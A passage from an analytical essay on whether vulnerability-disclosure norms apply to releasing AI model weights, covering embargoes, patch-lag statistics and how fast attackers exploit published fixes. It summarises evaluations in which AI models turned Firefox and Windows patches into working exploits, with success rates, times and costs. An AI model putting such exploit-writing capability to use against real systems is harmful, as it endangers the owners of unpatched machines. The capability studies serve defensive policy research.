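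Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) agreed in the same thread. He argued that a model that finds a bug for an honest researcher will also find it for a criminal who asks a similar question, so maintainers should treat the bug as "already publicly known". Greg Dahlman (2026) replied that this depends on the cost of the search, because a flaw that a small free model can find on a Mac Mini is different from one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. He also thought that dropping embargoes, which the lists already cap at 14 days, would interrupt maintainers more often without getting fixes out any faster.

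Lucas Holt (2026), who maintains a small operating system called MidnightBSD, argued for giving hobbyist maintainers some notice before a flaw is made public. Someone could use a language model to find a flaw in a small project, though perhaps nobody is looking. If a report becomes public in the middle of the day, a volunteer with a job can't fix the flaw until the evening. Holt didn't expect 90 days' notice, but "a few would be nice".

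Events soon supported Stanley's worry. In early May the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a serious Linux flaw, later called Dirty Frag, and agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors. Another researcher independently reported the bug nine hours after Kim did. The embargo broke within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* (2026).

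The Decoder's article also covers security analyst Himanshu Anand's argument that the 90-day norm rests on outdated assumptions: that a finder is probably alone, that any other finder will be slow, that the vendor has a comfortable lead, and that attackers need days or weeks to learn from a patch. When Anand reported a flaw that let people buy from an online shop without paying, the shop told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.

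These cases are striking, but they involve flaws that drew many people's attention, and they don't give a rate comparable to Herr's. If rediscovery really has become common, Arora, Telang and Xu's reasoning implies that embargoes should be shorter, because each day of secrecy does more harm, but not abolished, since somebody still has to write and test the patch. Rescorla's formula also favours disclosure more as r rises. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann reached a related result with a model that includes the attacker and the users: disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can find zero-days easily. People who favour publishing weights reason similarly when they say that attackers already have what they need.

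### From vulnerabilities to weights

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined the comparison between the two kinds of publication in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They wrote about AI research in general and worried that the field was borrowing conclusions from computer security without checking whether they fit. Their framework asks two things about attackers: whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether they are able to understand and use it. It asks three about defenders:

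- How many more people will work on a solution once the knowledge is public?
- Does an effective solution exist?
- How hard is it to get that solution to everyone who needs it?

Disclosing a software vulnerability is unusually helpful to defenders. Publication gets the vendor's attention, changing a few lines of code can remove the flaw completely, and the vendor can send the fix to customers over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore thought that disclosure often favours defence in software, but cautioned against assuming the same for AI research. For instance, there is no equivalent of a security update for convincing fake videos.

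A model that finds software flaws is an in-between case. Most of the harm it can do is through software, and each flaw it finds can be patched, so the case for publishing is stronger for hacking than for many other dangerous capabilities. But after a programmer writes a patch, it may still take months to reach a hospital. Weights also differ from a vulnerability report in several ways that change what delaying publication can achieve.

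A vulnerability report covers a single flaw and loses most of its value to attackers once owners have patched their systems. Published weights help attackers look for flaws in any program, so waiting for a vendor to finish a patch does not make publication safe.

The value of a delay depends partly on how often different models rediscover the same flaws. If they tend to find the same ones, keeping any one model secret achieves less, but giving defenders early access to it achieves more, because they will be fixing flaws that attackers would have found later. Anand's eleven reports are slight evidence of such overlap. If models mostly find different flaws, defenders can work for months and still leave attackers plenty of flaws to exploit. The overlap is probably greatest for flaws that are easy to find, so early access may work better against careless criminals than against a government that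 can fund a long search.

Competitors can also independently develop a comparable model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. This is far more likely than the rediscovery of an average flaw was in 2017, and it limits how long any delay stays useful.

Delaying the release of weights also doesn't put pressure on any single vendor. Project Zero's deadline works because Microsoft fears the publicity and can end the problem by releasing a patch. An announced date for publishing weights puts some pressure on every maintainer and every organisation that runs software, but none of them can make the release safe by finishing its own work. Volunteers like Holt get the same date as Microsoft. If the date brings a rush of new reports, it creates the kind of busy period in which Mitra and Ransbotham found early disclosure most harmful.

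The party that controls the timing also has the opposite incentive. In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, the vendor moves too slowly because it pays for the patch while its customers suffer most of the losses. A developer of model weights has a reason to move too quickly, because it loses users and attention while it waits, and other people suffer most of the losses if it publishes too soon. A coordinator for weights would therefore probably have to lengthen delays, which vulnerability coordinators spend much of their effort shortening.

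Published weights can't be taken back, and neither can a published description of a flaw, but the description becomes less useful to attackers as defences catch up. The attackers in Mitra and Ransbotham's data gave up on a flaw when that happened, and then had to find another way in. Someone running a capable model on their own machines can use it to look for the next flaw.

Defenders also get much more from weights than from a vulnerability report, which only helps an administrator install one update. With a model, they can search private company code that outside researchers never see and draft the fixes. This is the best reason to think publishing weights could do more good than publishing a flaw. But a hosted model can do the same work during the delay, so the extra benefit of weights goes mainly to defenders who can't get hosted access or can't rely on it.

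The comparison thus supports the general idea of letting defenders go first, which Landolt and colleagues apply to AI by asking how long defenders should have a better model than attackers. It does not support any particular number of days. Project Zero's 90 days is a reasonable time for one vendor to fix one flaw, but there is no reason it should suit the whole world's software.

### Harms without a patch

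Ransbotham and Mitra ask whether a scientist who discovers a way to create a deadly disease should publish it, and leave the question open. For a model that could help someone do this, the case for a temporary delay mostly disappears. Instead of a software patch, defenders with early access would need to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or treatment, possibly for a disease that does not exist yet. Waiting may still help if governments use the time to build general defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but that can take years, and patching statistics would not show when it was safe to stop waiting. A developer who wants to publish such a model would have to show that it adds little to what people can already do, that it lacks the dangerous knowledge, or that its safeguards will survive modification.

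## How long systems stay unpatched

The value of a head start depends on how quickly patches spread. The most widely quoted figures come from Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Verizon, an American telecoms company, compiles its annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) using data from almost a hundred contributors. The report tracks the patching of flaws that attackers have already used, as listed in CISA's KEV catalogue. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The sample covered more than 13,000 organisations, and the median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

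### What the 43 days measure

These figures count a flaw as fully fixed only when a company has dealt with it on every affected machine. They don't mean that owners patch half of all machines within 43 days, or that 74% of machines stay vulnerable. Suppose a company runs a vulnerable program on 200 computers. It updates 199 in the first week and the last one, a laptop whose owner was on leave, on day 43. The company's time is 43 days. If it never updates the laptop, the flaw counts toward the 74%, even though 99.5% of the company's computers are patched.

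Partial repair is the usual outcome. *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026), by the security company Zafran, gives more of the DBIR's breakdown. Companies had fixed nothing for 16% of the flaws, up from 12%. For the remaining 58%, they had patched some machines and not others.

The median is calculated across companies rather than machines. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, it is the time a company takes to fully fix one of its flaws, and the chart plots one value per company. If the 2026 edition uses the same method, a firm with 50 computers counts as much as one with 50,000. The median also presumably covers only the flaws that companies finished fixing, since the others have no finishing date. Companies finished fixing only 26%, so the 43 days would then describe the more successful cases. The measurement also seems to start when a scanner detects the flaw,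 which can be well after the fix became public, so the figure may leave out part of the patch lag.

The comparison with the previous year is also unreliable. In the 2025 edition, the median for the whole KEV catalogue was 38 days. The 32-day median was for edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access servers, which connect a company's network to the internet. GreyNoise (2025), which monitors internet attacks, gives the same two numbers. Verizon may have recalculated the earlier year with newer data. If it didn't, the slowdown was 5 days instead of 11. The fall from 38% to 26% isn't affected, because the 38% referred to the whole catalogue.

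### The shape of the curve

A survival curve plots the share of machines that are still unpatched against the time since some starting point. (The name comes from medicine, where the curve tracks patients who are still alive.) In the simplest case, owners patch a constant fraction of the remaining machines each day. If they have patched half of them after 43 days, the share left after t days is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/43)

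Owners then patch about 1.6% of the remaining unpatched machines each day. About 89% of machines are still exposed after a week, 62% after 30 days, 23% after 90 days and 0.3% after a year. If patching really worked like this, the number of exposed machines would halve every 43 days, so a developer could make it as small as they liked by waiting.

The best-measured patching curve comes from *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), for which the security company Qualys analysed more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations between 2022 and 2025. Each record is one flaw on one machine, and time is measured from when CISA adds the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

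| Days | Constant rate, 43-day median | Measured, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% |
| 7 | 89% | 63% |
| 21 | 71% | 33% |
| 90 | 23% | 12% |

The measured curve starts below 100% because some owners had installed the fix before CISA listed the flaw. It stays lower mainly because it counts individual machines, whereas the 43-day median measures the time until each company has fixed its last one. Only the shapes of the two curves can therefore be compared directly. For the first three weeks, owners dealt with a little over 4% of the remaining cases each day. From day 21 to day 90, they dealt with about 1.5% a day. At the earlier pace, less than 2% of cases would have been open at day 90, instead of 12%.

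Patching can slow over time even if staff don't lose interest. A hypothetical organization has 60 laptops, 30 servers and 10 devices that never get the fix. Staff patch half of the remaining unpatched laptops every week and half of the remaining unpatched servers every four weeks. After four weeks, about 29 of the 100 machines are still exposed. After 12 weeks, the laptops are done and about 14 machines remain, mostly devices. After a year, only the 10 devices are left. Each group's patching rate stays constant, but the total number of exposed machines drops steeply and then levels off because the machines that are easiest to patch get fixed first.

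*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes a slightly different version of the curve, which Qualys prepared for Verizon. In this version, 35% of cases are open at day 28, up from 27% a year earlier, and the curve flattens out at 9%, or about 47 million cases with "no near-term path to closure". Data from Tenable, another contributor to the DBIR, look worse. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly all product categories, more than half of the machines with KEV flaws remained unpatched.

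Estimates of patch lag depend heavily on what is measured. For the same year and the same catalogue, Abbasi reports a median of 9 days from detection to repair, Qualys an average of 21 days from listing, and Verizon a median of 43 days until the last machine is patched. People could therefore cite the first figure to argue that a two-week delay is generous, or the last to argue that it is useless.

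### Is there a speed limit?

The share of KEV cases that organisations fix within a week of detection has hardly changed in years. Verizon, quoted in runZero's *Beyond bugs* (2026), found that organisations "at their very best" fix 30% to 40% in that time, and suggested that this might be the "speed of light" for patching. Tod Beardsley, who wrote the runZero article and used to run CISA's vulnerability response section, thinks it is unrealistic to expect a company of any size to deal with every KEV flaw that quickly using current tools.

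Abbasi blames the volume of work. The number of KEV cases in Qualys' data grew from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, while the median repair time stayed the same. Organisations patched 30% more cases before CISA listed the flaw in 2025 than in 2024, but these early repairs fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of the total. Qualys acknowledges that the growth comes partly from covering more organisations, so it overstates how much harder any one security team's job has become. The median company's list still grew by about half in 2025.

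Qualys, which sells automated patching, concludes that only automation can close the gap. Its records can't establish that, because they don't compare organisations that automated with similar ones that didn't. They do make it plausible that staff time now limits how fast organisations patch. If it does, giving defenders early access to a capable model has a drawback, because every flaw they find adds an update to a queue that many companies already can't clear.

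### What older studies add

The share of vulnerable systems also fell steeply and then levelled off after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimates that between 24% and 55% of popular secure websites were vulnerable when the flaw became public in April 2014. Two days later, 11% of secure sites in the top million were vulnerable. Patching largely stalled after about two weeks, and 3% were still vulnerable almost two months after disclosure, even though the fix was free and the flaw was one of the most publicised in the history of the internet.

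Some owners in the tail didn't know their systems were still vulnerable. When the same team wrote to the operators of vulnerable servers, patching rose by nearly half compared with operators who had not yet been contacted. Notifying owners who don't know about the problem might get them to patch, while waiting longer would not.

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015) tracked 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs, including browsers and document readers, on 8.4 million computers over five years. Programs that updated themselves got their patches significantly sooner. The researchers also found that patching one program often wasn't enough, because another program on the same computer can contain the same faulty code. The makers of the two programs released their fixes a median of 11 days apart, and at most 118 days apart.

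Since then, automatic updates have become standard in browsers, on phones and on home computers, so the old figures for such software are probably too pessimistic. But plenty of software is still patched only when someone installs the update. WinRAR, a widely used file-compression program, did not update itself when a serious flaw became public in 2023. Organisations took an average of 137 days to fix it, according to Qualys, and about 15% of vulnerable systems were still unpatched a year later. Administrators also tend to delay server updates, because they want to check that an update won't break the programs that depend on it.

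### Ordinary flaws wait longer

KEV flaws show patching at its fastest. CISA says they should be the top priority for repair, and attackers used less than 4% of all known vulnerabilities, according to Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024). Empirical Security's *The KEV Paradox* notes that KEV flaws make up only about 1% of the flaws waiting for repair in organisations' systems. Security teams that repair these first must leave many of the others until later.

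In Bitsight's 2023 data, the median KEV flaw took 174 days to resolve and the median flaw outside the catalogue took 621 days, according to Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*. Organisations missed CISA's deadlines for more than 60% of the KEV flaws. The 174-day median is about four times Verizon's figure, which is a reason to distrust both as worldwide estimates. The ratio between Bitsight's two medians is more informative because both come from the same company's data.

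This matters for a head start because a flaw that a model has just found is not in the KEV catalogue, since no attacker is known to have used it. Under the usual rules, its patch therefore gets low priority, along with thousands of others. Some administrators will hurry if the vendor labels the update critical. But if owners treat the fixes from an early-access programme like ordinary updates, the wait could be closer to Bitsight's 621 days than to Verizon's 43.

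Edgescan tests the security of hundreds of organisations. Its *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026) found that customers took a mean of 54.81 days to close high and critical flaws in web applications and the interfaces programs use to exchange data, an improvement on earlier years. The most common serious flaw on public websites was SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to a database through a web form. It usually results from a mistake in the organisation's own code, so the 55 days often include writing the fix as well as installing it. Edgescan also supplies data to the DBIR, so its figure is not a fully independent check on Verizon's.

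### Machines that never get the fix

A median doesn't show how long the slower half takes. Verizon's 2025 edition reported a median of 32 days to fully fix 17 flaws in edge devices. For the same flaws, a Tenable researcher found an average of 209 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon's DBIR Reveals 34% Jump in Vulnerability Exploitation*. The two companies may have used different samples, but a gap that wide is typical when a few machines take years. Qualys found a similar gap within its own data for Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a popular toolkit for building web applications. The average repair took 266 days, more than five times the median. Qualys attributes such gaps to forgotten servers, laptops that rarely connect to the office, equipment the IT department doesn't know about, and jobs that staff keep putting off.

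For some products, even the median time to patch is long. It was 232 days for a flaw in Cisco IOS XE, the software on many of Cisco's routers and switches, 231 days for one in F5 equipment that directs traffic to servers, and 530 days for ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs. Restarting an office router to update it cuts off everyone who uses it, so an administrator may have to schedule an outage at night and have a way to restore the old version if the update fails.

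Industrial, medical and embedded devices have the same problem in a more severe form. Xiao and colleagues' point about maintenance windows and vendor firmware applies to all of them:

- A factory may be able to update a controller only when it stops the production line, perhaps once or twice a year. If the new software misbehaves, it can damage equipment or injure someone.
- A hospital has to wait for the scanner's manufacturer, as in the Parcel example, and then take the scanner out of use while a technician installs the new version.
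- Owners of cameras, home routers and building controls often don't know that the device contains software that needs updating. The manufacturer may stop issuing updates, or go out of business, while the device keeps working for another ten years.

The measured curves probably undercount these devices. Qualys can record only flaws that a scanner has detected, and nobody is scanning the storeroom machine in the Parcel example. The true share of systems that stay unpatched is therefore likely to be higher than 9%.

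No feasible delay is long enough for this group. On Qualys' measured curve, lengthening a delay from 21 days to 90 would cut the share of open cases from 33% to 12%. If the curve then levels off at about 9%, waiting another year would cut it by only a few more percentage points. The publication date makes no difference for a device whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. The owner has to replace the device, disconnect it, or put it behind equipment that blocks attackers.

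Publishing a model adds less risk than the number of unpatched systems suggests, because attackers already exploit many of these machines with old tools. Zafran reports Verizon's finding that nearly half of KEV flaws are under attack almost all the time, and that about 80% of those date from before 2024. If an exploit for a router has circulated since 2021, a new model adds little to the danger from that flaw. It adds more where a flaw is public but nobody has written an exploit, for instance because too few people use the product. This is often true of obscure industrial and medical devices.

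Attackers also get in without using unpatched software. Exploited flaws started 31% of the breaches in the 2026 DBIR, more than any other method, but runZero points out that the other 69% began in other ways, such as phishing or stolen passwords.

### Why small organisations lag

Most of these figures come from companies that sell scanning, testing or patching, so they describe customers who pay for security. Edgescan's customers range from Fortune 100 companies to small businesses, but a small business that pays for penetration tests is not typical. A dentist or village school with no security supplier is unlikely to appear in any of the data.

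*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls the least prepared organisations "trailing-edge organizations", defined by low investment and slowness to change, not by size. A large manufacturer with decades of old software can be one. Small organisations are more likely to qualify because they seldom have anyone whose job is to install updates, although a ten-person software firm may be an exception.

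One of the few figures on businesses in general comes from a UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, which found that only 32% had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. It also found that 40% had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. A policy is an imperfect guide to practice, since a business whose laptops update automatically may be well protected without one, and a business that has one may ignore it.

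Murphy and Stone's explanation is mostly economic. Prompt patching costs money, and it is worthwhile only if someone would otherwise have attacked. Until recently, an attack needed skilled people at many stages, from picking a target to moving through its network. There were far fewer such people than vulnerable companies, so most companies that neglected security could expect to be left alone. Much of the loss from a breach also falls on customers whose data leak, and the company is rarely liable for it. Neglecting security could therefore seem rational to an owner, although Murphy and Stone think many owners underestimate the risk even today. The software vendors in Arora, Telang and Xu's model delay for a similar reason.

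Cheaper attacks would change that calculation. An attacker who expects to make $500 by breaking into a small accountancy firm will look for a richer target if the work would take a skilled person two days. If a model can do most of that work for $20, the firm becomes worth attacking, even though its computers haven't changed. Its slow patching was tolerable only because attacking it wasn't worth the time.

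Some small organisations get quick patches without doing anything. A business that keeps its email and files with Google, or gives its staff Apple devices, benefits from those companies' large security teams. Murphy and Stone accept this but note that many customers also run enough software and equipment of their own to need to invest in security separately. For example, a clinic that moves its email to a cloud service still has to secure its X-ray machine.

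According to Murphy and Stone, companies like these tend to increase security spending sharply after an attack, and seldom before one. A successful head start postpones attacks, so these companies have little reason to change.

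## How quickly a published fix becomes an attack

The harm from slow patching depends on how soon attackers exploit a flaw. The best-known figure comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. It estimates that the mean time to exploit was −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the fix was released. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. If attacks typically start that early, installing a fix quickly might seem pointless, and so might holding back a model to give people time to install it.

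### Why a negative average doesn't make patching futile

The mean mixes zero-days with N-days. Suppose attackers exploited ten flaws in a year, seven of them 16 days before the fix and three of them 14 days after it. The mean is

(7 × −16 + 3 × 14) / 10 = −7 days

but anyone who installs fixes within 13 days escapes the attacks on those three flaws. If attackers use eight zero-days and two N-days the next year, with the same timing, the mean drops to −10 days, although nobody has become any faster at turning a fix into an exploit.

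Mandiant's average time to exploitation fell from 32 days to 5 in 2023. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 flaws in that year's analysis, or 70%, were zero-days, up from about 62% before. The other 41 were N-days, first exploited after a fix was available. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, attackers exploited 12% of the N-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Someone who installed every fix within a week would therefore have beaten the first known attack on about 70% of them. Attackers also reached N-days sooner than in earlier years. Only two went more than six months before an attack, compared with at least a quarter previously. All these dates are rough, because victims often don't reveal when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter.

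The mean also leaves out every flaw that nobody attacked. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued that year, according to VulnCheck's *2026 Exploit Intelligence Report* (2026).

Even when attackers exploit a flaw before a fix exists, the fix protects people from later attackers. At least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the fix came out in July 2025, and three more attacked it afterwards. An older study, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013), suggests that attacks can become far more common after a flaw is disclosed. It searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that had exploited a flaw before its disclosure. It found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously known were attacked early. The attacks had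 gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* (Dumitraş) gives a median of eight months. But 15 of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

That last figure counts distinct malicious files, and many could be repackaged copies of one exploit. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase. Their method also missed most of the zero-days that Symantec's analysts had identified, including many used in attacks through websites. Still, the pattern fits Rescorla's guess that secret attacks are much rarer than public ones. A model that anyone can download would let more people exploit a flaw after its disclosure.

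Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) still recommends rapid patching, particularly for internet-facing systems. According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure. The flaw then becomes less useful to them as more owners install the fix.

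### Are attackers getting faster?

The security companies Mandiant, Rapid7 and VulnCheck each measure how soon attackers use a flaw. For 2025, Mandiant reports a mean of −7 days, Rapid7 a median of 5 days, and VulnCheck a median of 120 days. The figures differ mostly because the companies count different flaws.

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) includes only flaws with high severity scores that CISA added to its KEV catalogue in the calendar year they were published. This excludes slower cases, such as a flaw published in November that CISA listed the following January. VulnCheck keeps its own, much larger list of exploited flaws and adds a flaw of any age when evidence of an attack first appears, so a flaw published in 2020 can enter the 2025 figures with a delay of five years.

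VulnCheck measures how quickly attackers exploit a flaw from the day its entry appears in CVE, the public catalogue that numbers known vulnerabilities. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity (2026) found that attackers had used 28.96% of the 884 flaws on VulnCheck's 2025 list on or before the day their entries appeared, up from 23.6% the year before. That figure includes some flaws that were not zero-days, though people often read it as the share of zero-days. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, that some vendors had warned the public before the attacks, and the CVE entry appeared only afterwards. VulnCheck wrote the entries for 81 of the 884 flaws itself. When somebody writes an entry because attacks are already happening, exploitation always comes before publication.

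Google uses a stricter test, counting a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers used it before a patch was publicly available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with about 256 flaws on VulnCheck's list that attackers used on or before publication day. The total of 90 is within the range of the previous four years and covers only detected and disclosed attacks.

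The trends within each company's data are more useful than the absolute numbers. Rapid7's median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and its mean from 61.0 to 28.5. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers another 495 flaws, and its median fell from 120 days to 80. The share that attackers used on or before publication day also fell, to 23.43%, so zero-days don't explain the drop in the median. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 75 flaws first attacked between one day and a month after publication, nearly as many as the 80 in all of 2025.

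That doesn't necessarily mean N-day attacks are speeding up. About 200 flaws came under attack by the end of their first month, including those used before publication, which is in line with earlier years. The mix of products also changed. A third of the flaws were in content management systems, the programs that run many websites, and most of those were in WordPress plugins. Attackers still first used 304 of the 495 flaws more than a month after publication, and 148 of those after more than a year.

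Powerful open models can't explain much of the speedup, because attackers were getting faster before they had models that could write difficult exploits on their own. GLM-5.2 came out two weeks before VulnCheck's data end, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Charrier and colleagues think Chinese espionage groups have become quicker at sharing exploits with one another, and Rapid7 attributes much of the speedup to criminals who specialise in selling access to networks.

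### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

Field data can't separate the time spent writing an exploit from the time attackers wait before using it. Xiao and colleagues measured only the writing time. Writing an exploit used to be slow, expert work. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used, and attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 N-days that Mandiant analysed in 2020.

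The Firefox half of the study used 18 security fixes to the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Each model got the source code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and no advisory describing the flaw. The first task was to trigger the flaw, crashing the old version but not the fixed one. With three attempts at each flaw, Claude Opus 4.5 triggered 2 of the 18, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and Mythos Preview triggered 14. Mythos Preview's quickest success took about 12 minutes, and 13 of its 14 took under 40 minutes.

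A crash alone is far from a useful attack, so the second task required a model to make the engine read a secret file that web code should never be able to reach, again only on the old version. Mythos Preview succeeded on 8 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 on two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on one each. Mythos Preview's fastest exploit took just under an hour and its slowest about 12 hours. The first exploit targeted a flaw whose fix became public 18 days before users could install it.

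Windows was a harder test, because the models had to work from compiled programs. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that Microsoft had fixed in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of them within six hours, for a total of about $2,200. It turned eight into complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700 altogether, or about $2,000 each. No other model produced a complete exploit, though Opus 4.8 came close.

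Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these and built a complete exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Administrators who use these ratings to decide which updates can wait may now be postponing the wrong ones.

The study showed what was possible in June, but not what an ordinary attacker could do. The reported times are the best of three attempts and assume that someone works on all the flaws at once. Mythos Preview failed to build a complete exploit for more than half the flaws in both sets. The Firefox tests ran the engine alone, without the rest of the browser's defences, and the Windows exploits are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. Anthropic switched off the safeguards on its public models for the tests, and only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview.

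### An open model against six Firefox releases

Ament and colleagues tested something closer to that in the autumn, using a model anyone could download and the complete Firefox browser. They had GLM-5.3 attack six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. For each version, the model could use only information that was public on the release date, which included fixes for later versions that were already visible in Mozilla's code. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

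GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The computing cost about $1,000 per version.

The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack once the set-up is built. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment for the model. A ransomware gang could afford that, but a teenager would need someone else to share a working set-up. An attacker would probably need to spend less than the full sum, because it also paid for research.

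On the most recent versions, the attacks needed both the flaw revealed by a public fix and the unpublished flaw that Mozilla fixed in its October 27 release. Ament and colleagues expect that repair to make similar attacks harder in the future, so GLM-5.3 might not do as well against the next six releases. An attacker with a working second flaw can pair it with whichever new fix is easiest to exploit, so Mozilla couldn't have stopped these attacks just by keeping its fixes secret until release day, unless it had kept every useful one secret.

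The team also spent around $100,000 on computing for similar attacks on Google's Chrome, but these failed. Chrome may be better defended, or the team may have needed better instructions or a more capable model. The team calls the failure weak evidence that Chrome is safe, and it hadn't yet tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, which looked stronger on early benchmarks. It also hadn't tried an open model on closed-source software such as Windows, and it makes no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

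The two studies measured success differently, so their rates aren't comparable. Anthropic gave a model one flaw at a time and counted how many it could exploit. Epoch AI tested whether a model could break into a given release by any route, which is what most attackers care about. This test is easier in one respect, because a single usable flaw is enough.

### What faster exploits do to exposure

The faster attackers write an exploit, the longer machines are exposed to it. At the constant patching rate used earlier, half of all machines are patched after 43 days, but the average is 62 days because some take far longer than the median. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, 62% of machines are still unpatched when it is ready. Because the rate is constant, those machines take another 62 days on average to get the fix, however long they have already waited. Averaged over all machines,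 including those patched in time, each spends 0.62 × 62, or about 38 days, unpatched while an exploit exists. If attackers need only one day, 98% of machines are still unpatched when the exploit is ready, and the average exposure rises to 61 days.

For a median patching time of m days and an exploit that arrives on day T, the average exposed time is

(m / ln 2) × 2^(−T/m)

| Exploit ready after | Median patching time 43 days | 7 days | 1 day |
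|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 38.2 days | 0.5 days | 0 days |
| 1 day | 61.0 days | 9.1 days | 0.7 days |
| 1 hour | 62.0 days | 10.1 days | 1.4 days |

Cutting the time attackers need to write an exploit from 30 days to one day adds 23 days of exposure for the slow patchers. Cutting it further, from one day to one hour, adds at most 23 hours, whatever the patching curve looks like. Once attackers can write an exploit in a day, an even faster model makes little difference to most organisations. They can reduce their exposure only by installing fixes sooner or by running software with fewer flaws. Halving the median patching time from 43 days to about 21 would reduce average exposure from 61 days to 30.

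Verizon's 43-day figure overstates how long a typical machine waits for a patch. Using the curve Qualys measured for individual machines, moving the exploit from day 30 to day 1 adds about 14 days of exposure, compared with 23 using Verizon's figure. Neither calculation estimates how likely an attack is on any given day.

Averages can hide how much faster exploits hurt organisations that patch promptly. Those with a median patch time of a week used to be almost completely safe from an exploit that took a month to write. When an exploit takes one day, their exposure rises from half a day to nine days. Prompt patching still leaves them far better off than slow patchers, but it no longer happens before nearly every attack.

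The example also assumes that somebody would have written the exploit eventually. If nobody would have, an exploit that is now easy to write raises the exposed time from zero to 61 days. Since attackers use so few of the flaws that become public, these additional exploits could matter more than faster ones, and a count of days to exploit would not capture their effect.

### Weekly updates

Browser makers have started to respond. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from roughly monthly to weekly, and Chrome now updates weekly too. If every fix went into the next weekly release, users would wait at most seven days after a fix became public before they could install it, and three and a half days on average. The median wait in Anthropic's sample was 19 days.

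Seven days is still longer than the 12 to 48 hours that GLM-5.3 took. The six Firefox versions it broke into came out over less than six weeks, so Firefox was already close to the weekly schedule. Some fixes wait in test versions of the browser before they reach ordinary users, and Ament and colleagues want vendors to shorten that wait. They also advise against publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws.

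Weekly releases work for browsers because the browser downloads the update itself and the user only has to restart it. On Windows, installation can add days even with good tools. Xiao and colleagues looked at Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates company computers in stages. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits would have been ready before any of those devices received the update. Microsoft can already ship urgent fixes outside its monthly schedule, and some of them need no restart.

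For a server that an administrator updates by hand, more frequent releases may just mean more updates to test. CISA has instead tried to get organisations to install patches sooner. According to VulnCheck, a CISA directive recommends patching within as little as three days when a flaw is already under attack, easy to exploit automatically, severe in its effects, or exposed to the internet. That would be a large change for organisations whose median time to patch is 43 days.

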